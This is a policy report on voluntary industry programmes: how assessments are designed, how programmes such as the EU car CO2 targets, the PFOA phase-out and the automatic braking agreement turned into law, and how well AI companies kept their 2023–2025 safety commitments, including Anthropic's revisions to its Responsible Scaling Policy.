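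Repeat checks will not transfer easily to every hazard. A second team can measure the same chimney, but two competent assessors may honestly disagree about whether a safety case is convincing. Repeat checks of safety cases should therefore look for problems that are harder to dispute, such as missing evidence or tests that never took place.

### Government inspection

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system because it thought inspections were failing to enforce pollution standards. The state regulator oversees about 20,000 plants, but in the year before the experiment it inspected nearly 80 per cent of the plants whose audits Duflo and colleagues later studied. It cited about a quarter of them for violations, and about a tenth had their utilities disconnected. Even so, 44 per cent of the repeat readings under the old audit system were above the legal limit.

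A government inspector doesn't depend on the company for income and can often impose penalties that an assessor can't. But a voluntary programme goes beyond the law, so inspectors may have no power to enforce its extra promises. The EPA found weak management systems among Performance Track members during site visits, but its main sanction was removal from the programme. Routinely inspecting every promise is expensive, but inspections are useful when an assessor reports a serious problem or a company refuses to cooperate.

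### Confidentiality and publication

Companies have reasonable arguments for certifying themselves. They know their own operations best, and they avoid paying an outsider to learn them. The chemical and forest-products associations both argued that a company's own commitment to the standard should be enough.

Companies also have reasons to keep outside assessments confidential. Staff may be more open with a reviewer if their answers will stay out of newspapers and lawsuits, and some findings reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. Lenox adds that activists may target a company because it publishes detailed data they can scrutinise. Potoski and Prakash's work on ISO 14001 suggests that audits can improve compliance even when the results stay private.

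Advocates can reply that under a confidential system the public must trust the companies whose conduct is in doubt. King and Lenox call membership of such a programme a potential "smoke screen", because it makes good and bad companies look alike. They could test Responsible Care only because a separate law required companies to publish their toxic releases. The industry associations gradually moved towards outside verification because self-certification had limited public credibility.

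The Gujarat experiment suggests that audit reports don't always need to be published. The auditors sent their reports to the regulator, and plants reduced their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on them. Confidentiality is much easier to defend when the report goes to an authority that can penalise the company and often does. Voluntary programmes usually lack such an authority, so publication may be the only way a bad finding can have consequences for the company.

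A sponsor can publish a summary and send the full report to a public agency, which protects most of what companies legitimately want to keep private. The summary should name the assessor, give the scope, date and conclusion of the assessment, and list any problems the company has not fixed.

### An assessment clause

A designer can use the evidence from these programmes to draft the terms of an assessment.

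| Term | What the clause should provide | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and payment | The sponsor assigns an assessor from an approved list and pays a fee that covers the full work, using a levy on participants | Companies shop for lenient or cheap assessors |
| Qualifications | Assessors need specific skills, must disclose other work for the company, and leave the list if they file false reports | Nobody can tell who is competent |
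| Scope | The assessor tests results as well as procedures, against a list of promises that the company cannot shorten | A good system on paper hides poor performance |
| Access | The assessor can see records, interview staff, take its own measurements and make some visits without notice | Companies prepare for the visit |
| Repeat checks | A second assessor repeats a random share of the work | The first assessor has no reason to be accurate |
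| Publication | The sponsor publishes a summary, and a public agency receives the full report | Only the company learns of a bad finding |
| A bad finding | The company gets a deadline and pays for a second assessment; if it fails again, the sponsor publicly suspends and then removes it | Members keep the programme's reputation without meeting its obligations |
| A refusal | The sponsor removes any company that refuses an assessment and publishes its name | Companies avoid bad findings by avoiding assessors |

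These terms make participation more burdensome, so a designer should look for other checks that the assessment could replace. Many chemical distributors supported compulsory audits because each of their suppliers had been auditing them separately, with its own procedure. Customers or suppliers can also share the cost. A group of 18 manufacturers paid for more detailed checks on distributors that handled particularly hazardous chemicals. These checks covered how staff actually unloaded trucks, as well as whether the company had a written procedure.

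The sponsor should also plan for one of its largest participants failing a check, because expelling that company could end the programme. Publishing the finding or withdrawing a particular benefit, such as faster approval, is easier than expulsion, and a company is more likely to believe that the sponsor would do it.

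## Turning a voluntary programme into law

The sponsor of a voluntary programme can at most expel a participant, and it can do nothing to a company that never joined. A binding rule can apply to both. Governments have turned voluntary programmes into binding rules in at least four ways, each of which depended on something that already existed.

| Route | Example | What had to be in place |
|---|---|---|
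| Companies miss a voluntary target, and lawmakers set a binding one | European cars, 1998 to 2009 | A numerical target, official data showing the shortfall, and lawmakers willing to act |
| Participants meet the goal, and an agency restricts anyone who would bring the hazard back | The chemical PFOA, 2006 to 2020 | Workable substitutes, and legal power over companies outside the programme |
| Companies do what they promised, and lawmakers decide that the promise was too weak | Automatic braking, 2016 to 2024 | Evidence of harm that the promise did not address, and technology that could do better |
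| Few companies volunteer information, and an agency makes them report it | Nanomaterials, 2008 to 2017 | Legal power to require reports, and an estimate of what was missing |

California, New York and the European Union have since made some of AI developers' commitments binding. The routes in the table come from a few cases, so other routes probably exist.

### A missed target: carbon dioxide from European cars

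In 1995 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, adopted a strategy to cut carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions from new cars through voluntary commitments by car makers, better consumer information and tax measures. *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars*, a briefing by the environmental campaign group Transport & Environment, gives the target as an average of 120 grams per kilometre by 2005, or 2010 at the latest. While negotiating with the industry, the Commission undertook to consider binding legislation if the talks failed.

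The talks led ACEA, the European car makers' association, to promise in 1998 that it would cut its members' average to 140 grams by 2008. That was 25 per cent below the 1995 level of 186, according to DieselNet's *EU* summary of the agreement. The Japanese and Korean associations promised the same average by 2009. The three associations' members sold more than 99 per cent of the new cars registered in the EU in 2008.

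The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 5 February 1999 on the reduction of CO2* (1999) also stated that the Commission intended to propose a law if ACEA missed the 2008 target or made too little progress towards it. The Commission would not act if it was satisfied that the failure was due to factors beyond ACEA's control. From 2000 an EU law required member states to report official data on new cars every year, so nobody had to rely on the car makers' own figures.

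The interim range of 165 to 170 grams for 2003, one of the planned measures of progress, was too easy to meet. The table compares ACEA's results with a straight line from the 1995 level to the target.

| Grams of CO2 per km | 1995 | 2000 | 2003 | 2006 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACEA average | 186 | 170.4 | 163.7 | 160.8 | 153.3 |
| Straight line to the target | 186 | 168.3 | 157.7 | 147.1 | 140 |

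By 2003, ACEA had done better than the interim range required but was still 6 grams behind a straight-line path to its target. It had been cutting 2.8 grams a year and now needed to cut 4.7. Over the next three years it cut about 1 gram a year.

The figures from 2000 come from the European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010), which also shows that new cars were becoming more powerful and heavier. Their average engine power rose from 77 kilowatts in 2002 to 84 in 2007, and their average weight rose by 32 kilograms between 2004 and 2007. Car makers were probably using part of their gains in efficiency to sell heavier and more powerful cars. The target applied to ACEA's members as a group, so no single company was accountable for this.

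Officials knew early that the industry would miss its target. An anonymous EU source predicted an average of 145 to 148 grams for 2008 and said that it was "politically incorrect to say it", according to Just Auto's *Cars won't make 08 CO2 goal*. That prediction proved too optimistic. By April 2006 makers needed to cut emissions by 4.3 per cent a year to meet the target, according to Transport & Environment calculations reported in IEMA's *Carmakers fail to deliver on CO2 cuts* (2006). In 2003 ACEA and its Japanese counterpart had already said they saw no cost-efficient technical way to reach the Commission's more ambitious goal of 120 grams by 2012, according to a summary in the European Parliament's *Air pollution* file.

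In February 2007, almost two years before the deadline passed, the Commission announced that it would propose a law, which the EU adopted in April 2009. ACEA's members ended with an average of 153.3 grams, having made about 71 per cent of the promised cut. The Commission's earlier practice of deducting 0.7 per cent for a change in the test procedure would have lowered that average only to about 152 grams.

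Transport & Environment wrote in *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) that recognition of this failure inspired the binding targets. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) give a slightly different reason. They acknowledge progress towards 140 grams and justify the law by the likely failure to reach 120. Missing the industry's own target mattered, but so did the tougher public goal, which the voluntary programme was unlikely to meet.

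The law built on the programme's monitoring scheme, counted the same kinds of technical improvement and applied to the same category of newly registered cars. It corrected the programme's main weakness by giving each manufacturer its own target. The overall average was to be 130 grams, and a manufacturer that exceeded its target in any year from 2012 had to pay a premium. Each target applied to 65 per cent of the manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and to all of them from 2015, according to the IEA's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009 on emission performance standards for new passenger cars*. A further target of 95 grams applied from 2020.

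Average emissions from all new cars fell by 3.3 per cent in 2008, the largest drop since monitoring began. Transport & Environment credited the approaching regulation, along with record oil prices and new car taxes linked to CO2. The financial crisis may also have played a part, although the Commission found no substantial shift to smaller cars. The timing fits the idea that a credible threat of regulation makes companies act, but one year with several possible causes is weak evidence.

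### A met target: the PFOA programme

PFOA is one of the PFAS, a large family of synthetic chemicals with hundreds of industrial uses. It persists in the environment, accumulates in people's blood and harms laboratory animals. In January 2006 the EPA asked eight companies to cut PFOA and related long-chain PFAS in their factory emissions and products by 95 per cent by 2010, and to work towards eliminating them by 2015. All eight had signed up by 1 March.

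The eight companies made or processed most of these chemicals, so the EPA needed only a few signatures to cover most of the hazard. They submitted baseline figures in October 2006 and reported progress every October after that. They also agreed to work with the EPA on common laboratory methods so that their reductions could be compared.

All eight companies say they met the goals, according to the EPA's *Fact Sheet* on the programme. Most stopped making and importing long-chain PFAS and switched to other chemicals, and the rest left the PFAS business. By early 2012 the industry had developed more than 150 alternatives, according to ISHN's *EPA says industry is voluntarily reducing toxic chemicals* (2012).

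The evidence for the result is good but incomplete. The companies published percentages and gave the EPA the detailed figures in confidence. The EPA suggested 2000 as the baseline year, but some companies used more than one baseline year. No independent assessor checked the reports. EPA (2006) said it was starting work to add PFOA and related chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory, which would have given the public a separate source of data. EPA (2020) records that it added 172 PFAS to the inventory in June 2020, after Congress ordered it to.

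The American Chemistry Council's *PFAS Stewardship and Regulation* cites data from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showing a dramatic fall in blood levels of the older PFAS. These data are useful because they don't depend on the companies' reports. But the fall reflects more than this programme's effect, since US manufacture of PFOS, a related chemical, was last reported to the EPA in 2002.

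A company that had never joined the voluntary programme could still start making or importing PFOA. To close this gap, the EPA proposed a significant new use rule in January 2015, the year of the elimination goal. Under such a rule, anyone who wants to make, import or process a listed chemical for a covered use must notify the EPA at least 90 days beforehand, which gives the agency time to review the plan and restrict it if necessary. The EPA's *Significant New Use Rule* (2020) also applies to importers of some products that contain these chemicals in a surface coating.

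The rule cost the eight companies little because they had already given up the uses it restricted. They had also spent money on substitutes, so they stood to gain if it kept out rivals selling the older and possibly cheaper chemicals. The same incentive existed when governments tightened the treaty on CFCs after DuPont promised to stop making them. The idea that the companies' interests helped get the PFOA rule adopted is an inference.

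The rule is narrower than a ban. According to the EPA's fact sheet, updated in September 2026, companies outside the programme may still produce, import and use PFOA. The EPA took more than five years to finalise the 2015 proposal, according to the *EPA PFAS Timeline* by the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organisation. That is longer than the voluntary programme took to go from its launch to its 95 per cent deadline.

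### A promise that became too weak: automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or lasers to detect a likely crash and applies the brakes if the driver does not react. In September 2015 NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, brokered a commitment by ten car makers to fit it to their vehicles. In January 2016 three advocacy groups, Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Public Citizen, petitioned NHTSA to require the technology. In March NHTSA and IIHS announced that 20 car makers, with more than 99 per cent of US sales, had joined the voluntary agreement.

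Under the terms in IIHS (2016), automatic emergency braking would be standard on virtually all vehicles of up to 8,500 pounds from September 2022, and on those of up to 10,000 pounds from September 2025. To qualify, a system had to cut the vehicle's speed by 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both, so a car that approached an obstacle at 25 mph and hit it at 15 mph would pass. Each maker's commitment letter and annual progress report went into a public docket.

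NHTSA estimated that the agreement would make automatic braking standard three years sooner than a regulation could, and IIHS estimated that this would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries. The announcement gave no estimate for deaths. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety said the required performance was so low that the agreement would save few if any lives, according to the Associated Press (2016). He also called the agreement unenforceable and said it should have included a test at 40 mph (*CAS Calls NHTSA-Auto Industry Secret Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Deal*, Center for Auto Safety, 2016). Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, argued that the long lead time was meant to save companies the cost of redesigning vehicles early, according to PBS's *Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars by 2022*.

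The groups also objected that NHTSA had negotiated in secret. NHTSA put minutes of the meetings in the docket, and the minutes mention a separate meeting with advocates in January 2016. But the agency lists only car makers, their associations, IIHS and the US and Canadian governments as attending the negotiations.

NHTSA rejected the petition in January 2017, after the groups had sued it for missing the deadline to reply. In its notice in the Federal Register (2017), the agency relied heavily on the agreement, arguing that the agreement and consumer safety ratings together would produce benefits "substantially similar" to those of a rule, and sooner. It saw no evidence of a market failure that would justify regulation and wanted to use its staff on other rules. It added that it could start a rulemaking later if necessary.

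The car makers kept their promise to fit automatic braking to 95 per cent of their vehicles. Four had done so by 2019, and about 90 per cent of new light vehicles built in 2022 had it. In December 2026 IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported that all 20 had met the target for the heavier vehicles too. Many current systems perform much better than the agreement required.

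But the agreement did not cover most of the harm. In the preamble to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), NHTSA said that the vast majority of deaths, injuries and property damage happen at speeds above 25 mph, the agreement's highest test speed. The agreement also did not require pedestrian detection. By 2024, Congress had already ordered NHTSA, in the infrastructure law of November 2021, to require automatic braking on all new passenger vehicles.

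The 2024 standard requires far more than the agreement did. A vehicle must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and apply its brakes at up to 90 mph when a collision with another vehicle is imminent. NHTSA estimated the standard would save at least 362 lives a year and gave most makers until September 2029 to comply.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association that had found AV STEP too burdensome, asked NHTSA to reconsider the standard and sued in January 2025 after the agency left it largely unchanged. In its press release, *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation's Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), the Alliance said that it supported the technology but that, according to NHTSA's own data, only one tested vehicle met the stopping requirements. It wanted Europe's existing standard,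 which allows a system to reduce the severity of some crashes without avoiding them. NHTSA had reported that many 2019 and 2020 models repeatedly avoided collisions in its tests, some of them at higher speeds than its existing procedures used. Both claims can be true, because a car can pass many of the tests without passing all of them.

The industry also used the voluntary agreement as an argument against the rule. After the 2024 election, the Alliance complained in a letter to President Trump, quoted in its *Statement on NHTSA's Rejection of Automatic Emergency Braking Petition* (2024), that NHTSA had not built on the 2016 commitment. Consumer Reports had agreed in 2016 to help monitor that commitment, but its *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* supported the rule.

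The court has not decided the case. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that the court put it on hold in February 2025 while the new administration reviewed the standard. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. Its *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says that current systems still struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. NHTSA also asked for comments on whether the requirements are practicable and could cause unexpected braking, so it may change more than the date. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA finalises a change.

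Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary, noting that the 2024 standard gave the industry more than five years to comply, almost three of which remained. On NHTSA's 2024 estimate, the two-year delay would eventually lead to about 700 more deaths if car makers could meet the original date. The two sides disagree about whether they could.

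### The cases compared

| | European cars | PFOA | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number and a date | 140 g/km by 2008 | 95 per cent cut by 2010, elimination by 2015 | 95 per cent of vehicles, from 2022 and 2025 |
| Public data | Official, but progress judged by association | Percentages from each company, with details confidential | Reports from each company in a public docket |
| Legal authority in reserve | A written threat to propose a law, which EU lawmakers would have to pass | Existing power over new uses | Existing power to set standards, which NHTSA declined to use until Congress ordered it |
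| Few participants | Three associations | Eight companies | 20 companies |
| Rivals who gain if laggards are bound | Some, though the law softened the effect | The eight participants | Very few |
| Did companies keep the promise? | No | They say so | Yes |
| Binding rule | Stricter average, with a target for each company | Notice before new uses | Much stricter performance |

Numerical targets with deadlines did more to settle whether companies had kept their promises than whether those promises were good enough. The data showed that the European programme had missed its target and that the braking programme had succeeded, but lawmakers wrote stricter requirements in both cases. They compared each programme with an outside standard, which was the EU's 120-gram goal for the first and the speeds at which fatal crashes happen for the second. That comparison is harder to make when a sponsor publishes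 only progress towards its own target.

Backup legal powers helped only when someone used them. NHTSA had the power to set a braking standard in 2016 and chose not to. The Commission, which could only propose a law, announced one before its deadline had passed. A programme's designer should therefore ask whether the power exists, who would have to use it, and what would make them do so.

Having few participants seems to have made agreement easier in all three cases. Each group also covered most or nearly all of its market, so a binding rule would add few new companies. The rule was mainly useful in the car cases for raising or enforcing the obligation on companies that had already volunteered, and in the PFOA case for stopping outsiders from taking up what the eight participants had abandoned.

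Industries seem to have fought a rule less hard when some companies would gain from seeing rivals bound by it, but such gains seem to explain less about whether the rule passed. The PFOA participants had already paid to leave the market that the rule restricted. Almost no car maker could meet the 2024 braking standard, so hardly any would have gained from binding their competitors to it, and their association went to court. European car makers were in between. Makers whose cars already emitted less could have gained from a uniform limit, but the EU reduced that advantage by setting targets according to a car's weight, partly to avoid distorting competition.

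These inferences come from three programmes, all of which were followed by a law. Testing them properly would require looking at programmes with the same features that never became law. The 33/50 programme had a numerical target, a date and public data, but the binding limits that followed were due more to plans the EPA had already made. Those three features are evidently not enough on their own.

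### Do voluntary agreements delay law?

Advocates often argue that a voluntary agreement lets officials put off a rule. NHTSA's 2017 refusal of the petition is direct evidence that this happens, because the agency cited the agreement among its reasons.

NHTSA said that a standard often took six to ten years from research to full use in new vehicles. If it had started in January 2017, a rule could have been fully in force between 2023 and 2027, instead of 2029 or 2031. By that estimate, the refusal delayed a rule by roughly two to eight years. This probably overstates what was lost, because an earlier standard would have been weaker. The petitioners asked for the tests that NHTSA was using or planning for its safety ratings at the time, and the agency later said that the technology had matured a great deal since the agreement.

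The ratings were the other half of NHTSA's case for not regulating, and they were delayed too. In September 2025, at the industry's request, the agency postponed by one model year a ratings update that included pedestrian braking, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025).

The European agreement also took up time. The law came eleven years after ACEA's promise and did not cover all of a manufacturer's cars until 2015. Nobody knows whether EU governments would have accepted binding limits in 1998. The agreement did give them a monitoring system and evidence that a collective promise was not working, and they used both in the law.

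However, the voluntary PFOA programme was faster than the law at almost every stage, and waiting for a rule would probably have meant more years of emissions. The braking agreement put basic systems into nearly all new cars well before any regulation could have. Experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found that modest programmes weakened support for regulation when nearly the whole industry had joined. The braking agreement was such a programme, but Congress still ordered a rule five years later. The agreement may have weakened support in the meantime, since the first bills containing the requirement date from 2020.

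An agreement can therefore bring some safety improvements forward and postpone the rest. How much it postpones seems to depend on whether anyone is required to reconsider a binding rule. NHTSA promised to monitor the car makers continuously and to consider a rule if necessary, but it set no date for that decision and no result that would trigger it. The Commission set a trigger but weakened it with a lenient interim range and an exception for factors outside the industry's control.

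A sponsor who wants to keep the option of a law can write a better trigger into the programme at the start. The trigger should name the legal power the government would use, the official who must decide, and the date of the decision. Interim targets should lie on a straight line to the final one, or the sponsor should publish, after each interim result, the rate of improvement still needed to reach the final target. If the programme misses a target and the government decides not to regulate, it should have to publish its reasons.

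The trigger also has to work when companies meet their target. The braking agreement would have passed any test based only on its own target, so the review should assess how much of the harm remains and whether the technology can now do better. Companies may resist such a clause because keeping their promise would no longer protect them from a stricter rule. The programme's designers might have to offer something in return, such as a guaranteed lead time before any new requirement applies.

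## Judging whether AI companies kept the commitments of 2023 to 2025

Neither of the two main sets of voluntary AI commitments before the accord of September 2026 required an official to decide by a fixed date whether the companies had done enough. Outsiders have therefore pieced together the companies' record, mostly from what the companies chose to publish.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. They promised to:

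1. test their models by trying to make them misbehave, which developers call red-teaming
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments
3. protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. help users recognise AI-generated audio and images
6. report what their models can and cannot do
7. study risks to society
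8. build AI that helps with problems such as disease and climate change

The companies intended these promises to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had made a second set of promises. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each to publish a frontier AI framework before the next summit, which opened in France on 10 February 2025. A framework had to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable, explain how it would stay below that level, and say what it would do if it could not. Four more companies joined later.

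Some of these promises are much easier to check than others.

| Source | Words of the promise | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| White House | "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope" | Mostly. A report exists or it doesn't, but the promise has no deadline. |
| White House | "establishing a robust insider threat detection program" | Only with access to the company, and "robust" has no definition. |
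| White House | "advancing privacy, protecting children" | No. Almost any step would count. |
| Seoul | "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" | Yes. It has a date and a public product. |
| Seoul | "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards fall short | Only if the company's thresholds are measurable and someone outside sees its test results. |

Where a commitment in the White House text mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than "the current industry frontier". If that frontier moves as companies release new models, the commitment covers a new model only if it is more powerful than all existing ones. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best one.

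In 2025, Google DeepMind published no safety report on its flagship model for weeks, and its first attempt that April had little detail, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The delay was obvious, but Google had not missed a set date because there was no deadline for reports.

### What the White House signatories disclosed

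*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check on the 2023 promises. It divides the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the excerpt described. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

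The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, and the best three (Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) each met two of the three indicators. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in their abstract and 22.9 per cent in their results, but only 17 per cent fits the company scores they describe.

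A zero in this research means that the team found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment, which does not show that the company broke it. The companies never promised to publish proof, except under the commitment on public reporting, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. Some of the zeros went to companies that mostly do not develop models and so have few weights to protect.

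Other scoring choices favoured the companies. A company that made no audio or image models automatically received all four points for labelling AI-generated content. Removing those points would lower the average from 53 to about 50 per cent. Wang and colleagues also credited companies for helpful steps even when their other actions worked against those steps. Meta, for example, earned the point on protecting children for its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

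The scores do not establish whether the commitments changed what companies did. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's practices already fitted the commitments better. The same self-selection problem made the EPA's 33/50 programme hard to evaluate. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they did because of it.

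Governments can check a promise more directly, without a scoring system, when the company has promised something to them. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

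### Who published a Seoul framework

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has tracked the frameworks. The edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* from March 2025, a month after the deadline, lists twelve frameworks. Its online index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows which signatories still had none at the end of that year.

| Status | Original signatories | Later signatories |
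|---|---|---|
| Framework published by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft only) | Magic, Nvidia |
| Something narrower published | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) | None |
| No framework by December 2025 | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, Minimax |

Ten of the original 16 companies, counting xAI with its draft, produced a framework by the deadline or within weeks of it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already published theirs by August 2024, when METR first compared them. Nine more frameworks appeared between then and March 2025. This timing is reasonable evidence that the Seoul deadline prompted some companies to write one.

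Not every published framework included everything the Seoul text required. In its December 2025 edition, METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks had capability thresholds, meaning abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that would require the company to add safeguards if a model had them. Eight frameworks had conditions for halting development and nine had conditions for halting deployment, but only six, those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had capability thresholds and both kinds of halting condition. A missing capability threshold is not always a breach, because the Seoul text also let companies define thresholds in other ways.

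Scorecards that judge quality give lower marks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, gave no signatory more than a B- and gave six an F, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that a company that copied the best practice of each peer would score 54 per cent, triple the median of the twelve frameworks. It also concludes that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether companies have kept them.

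The newest scorecard is the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI an F. Grades for safety frameworks alone ranged from B- to F.

These grades reflect the reviewers' view of good practice, so a low grade does not show that a company broke a promise. DeepSeek, for example, never signed the Seoul commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. The index is therefore more useful for establishing facts, such as whether a framework exists,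 than for deciding whether a company deserves a C or a D.

### One commitment judged step by step

The French developer Mistral's promise to publish a framework is a good test case because the obligation is clear and several outsiders have looked for the document.

| Step | Finding |
|---|---|
| Obligation | Publish a safety framework focused on severe risks |
| Date | 10 February 2025 |
| Evidence | Missing from METR's list in March 2025 and still missing that December; in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral to publish one |
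| Result | Not kept, and nearly 16 months late when the institute stopped collecting evidence |
| Consequence | Bad publicity, but no penalty from the programme |

Missing evidence counts for much more here than in Wang and colleagues' scores, because Mistral promised a public document. A framework that nobody outside the company can find does not meet that obligation.

The Seoul commitments name Mistral among the organisations that undertake to publish a framework and to explain changes of approach in public. Mistral could argue that it was exempt, because the commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones and its models never did. But it could have said so by the deadline, and Cohere and Naver, which are also some way behind the largest developers, published their frameworks.

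In response to the index, Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises open models, whose weights anyone can download, because the businesses that use them decide which safety controls to add. That is a fair objection to some of the grades, but it does not explain why Mistral had not published a framework, since Meta has also released open-weight models and did publish one.

Imposing consequences is the weakest step. The Seoul text assigns no one to check compliance and has no procedure for suspending or removing a signatory. The UK government last updated its page on the commitments three days before the deadline, to add more organisations. Mistral could therefore keep whatever reputation it had gained from signing, except among people who read the scorecards.

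### How Anthropic rewrote its own policy

A company can also change a promise before anyone has to judge whether the company kept it. Anthropic published the first frontier AI framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, Anthropic would have to use stricter safeguards, and it would pause development and deployment if those safeguards were not ready. By July 2026, Anthropic had published nine versions of the policy.

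| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Set safety levels and a commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Allowed six months between tests instead of three; widened an escape clause |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a weapons threshold and split the threshold for automated AI research |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its next security standard had to stop |
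| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to pause; added risk reports and a public list of safety goals |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Clarified thresholds and Anthropic's freedom to pause; let its oversight trust request outside reviews |

Anthropic made some of the early changes after its own lapses. Its version history (Anthropic, 2026) says that in the first year it completed one round of tests three days late, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then doubled the permitted interval, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. The lapses were small, and few companies publish such a list, but Anthropic extended a deadline that it had itself missed.

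Version 3.0 made a much larger change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) had promised not to "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moved several earlier promises, including security strong enough to stop theft by hostile states, to the industry recommendations. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) said of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

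Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness. Some safeguards required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It also argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) reports that Anthropic also said the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

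Critics replied that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firm. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One commenter there recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as depending on what competitors did. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and he asked why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic could not.

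Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, were at first fairly negative about Anthropic's new policy but became more positive. They point out that the old policy already had an escape clause in a footnote, that Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards, and that its new reports also cover some models it uses only internally. They doubted that the company would ever have kept its promise to pause. But they think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking it would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. The new system still relies largely on Anthropic to set its own goals and judge its own progress.

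On the public record, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before the promise required a pause. Nobody has identified a model that Anthropic released when its old policy required it to stop, so "broken" is too strong a word for its conduct under that policy. The change still makes the original promise less valuable, because a pause clause is supposed to matter when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic removed the clause because it expected a pause to become too expensive.

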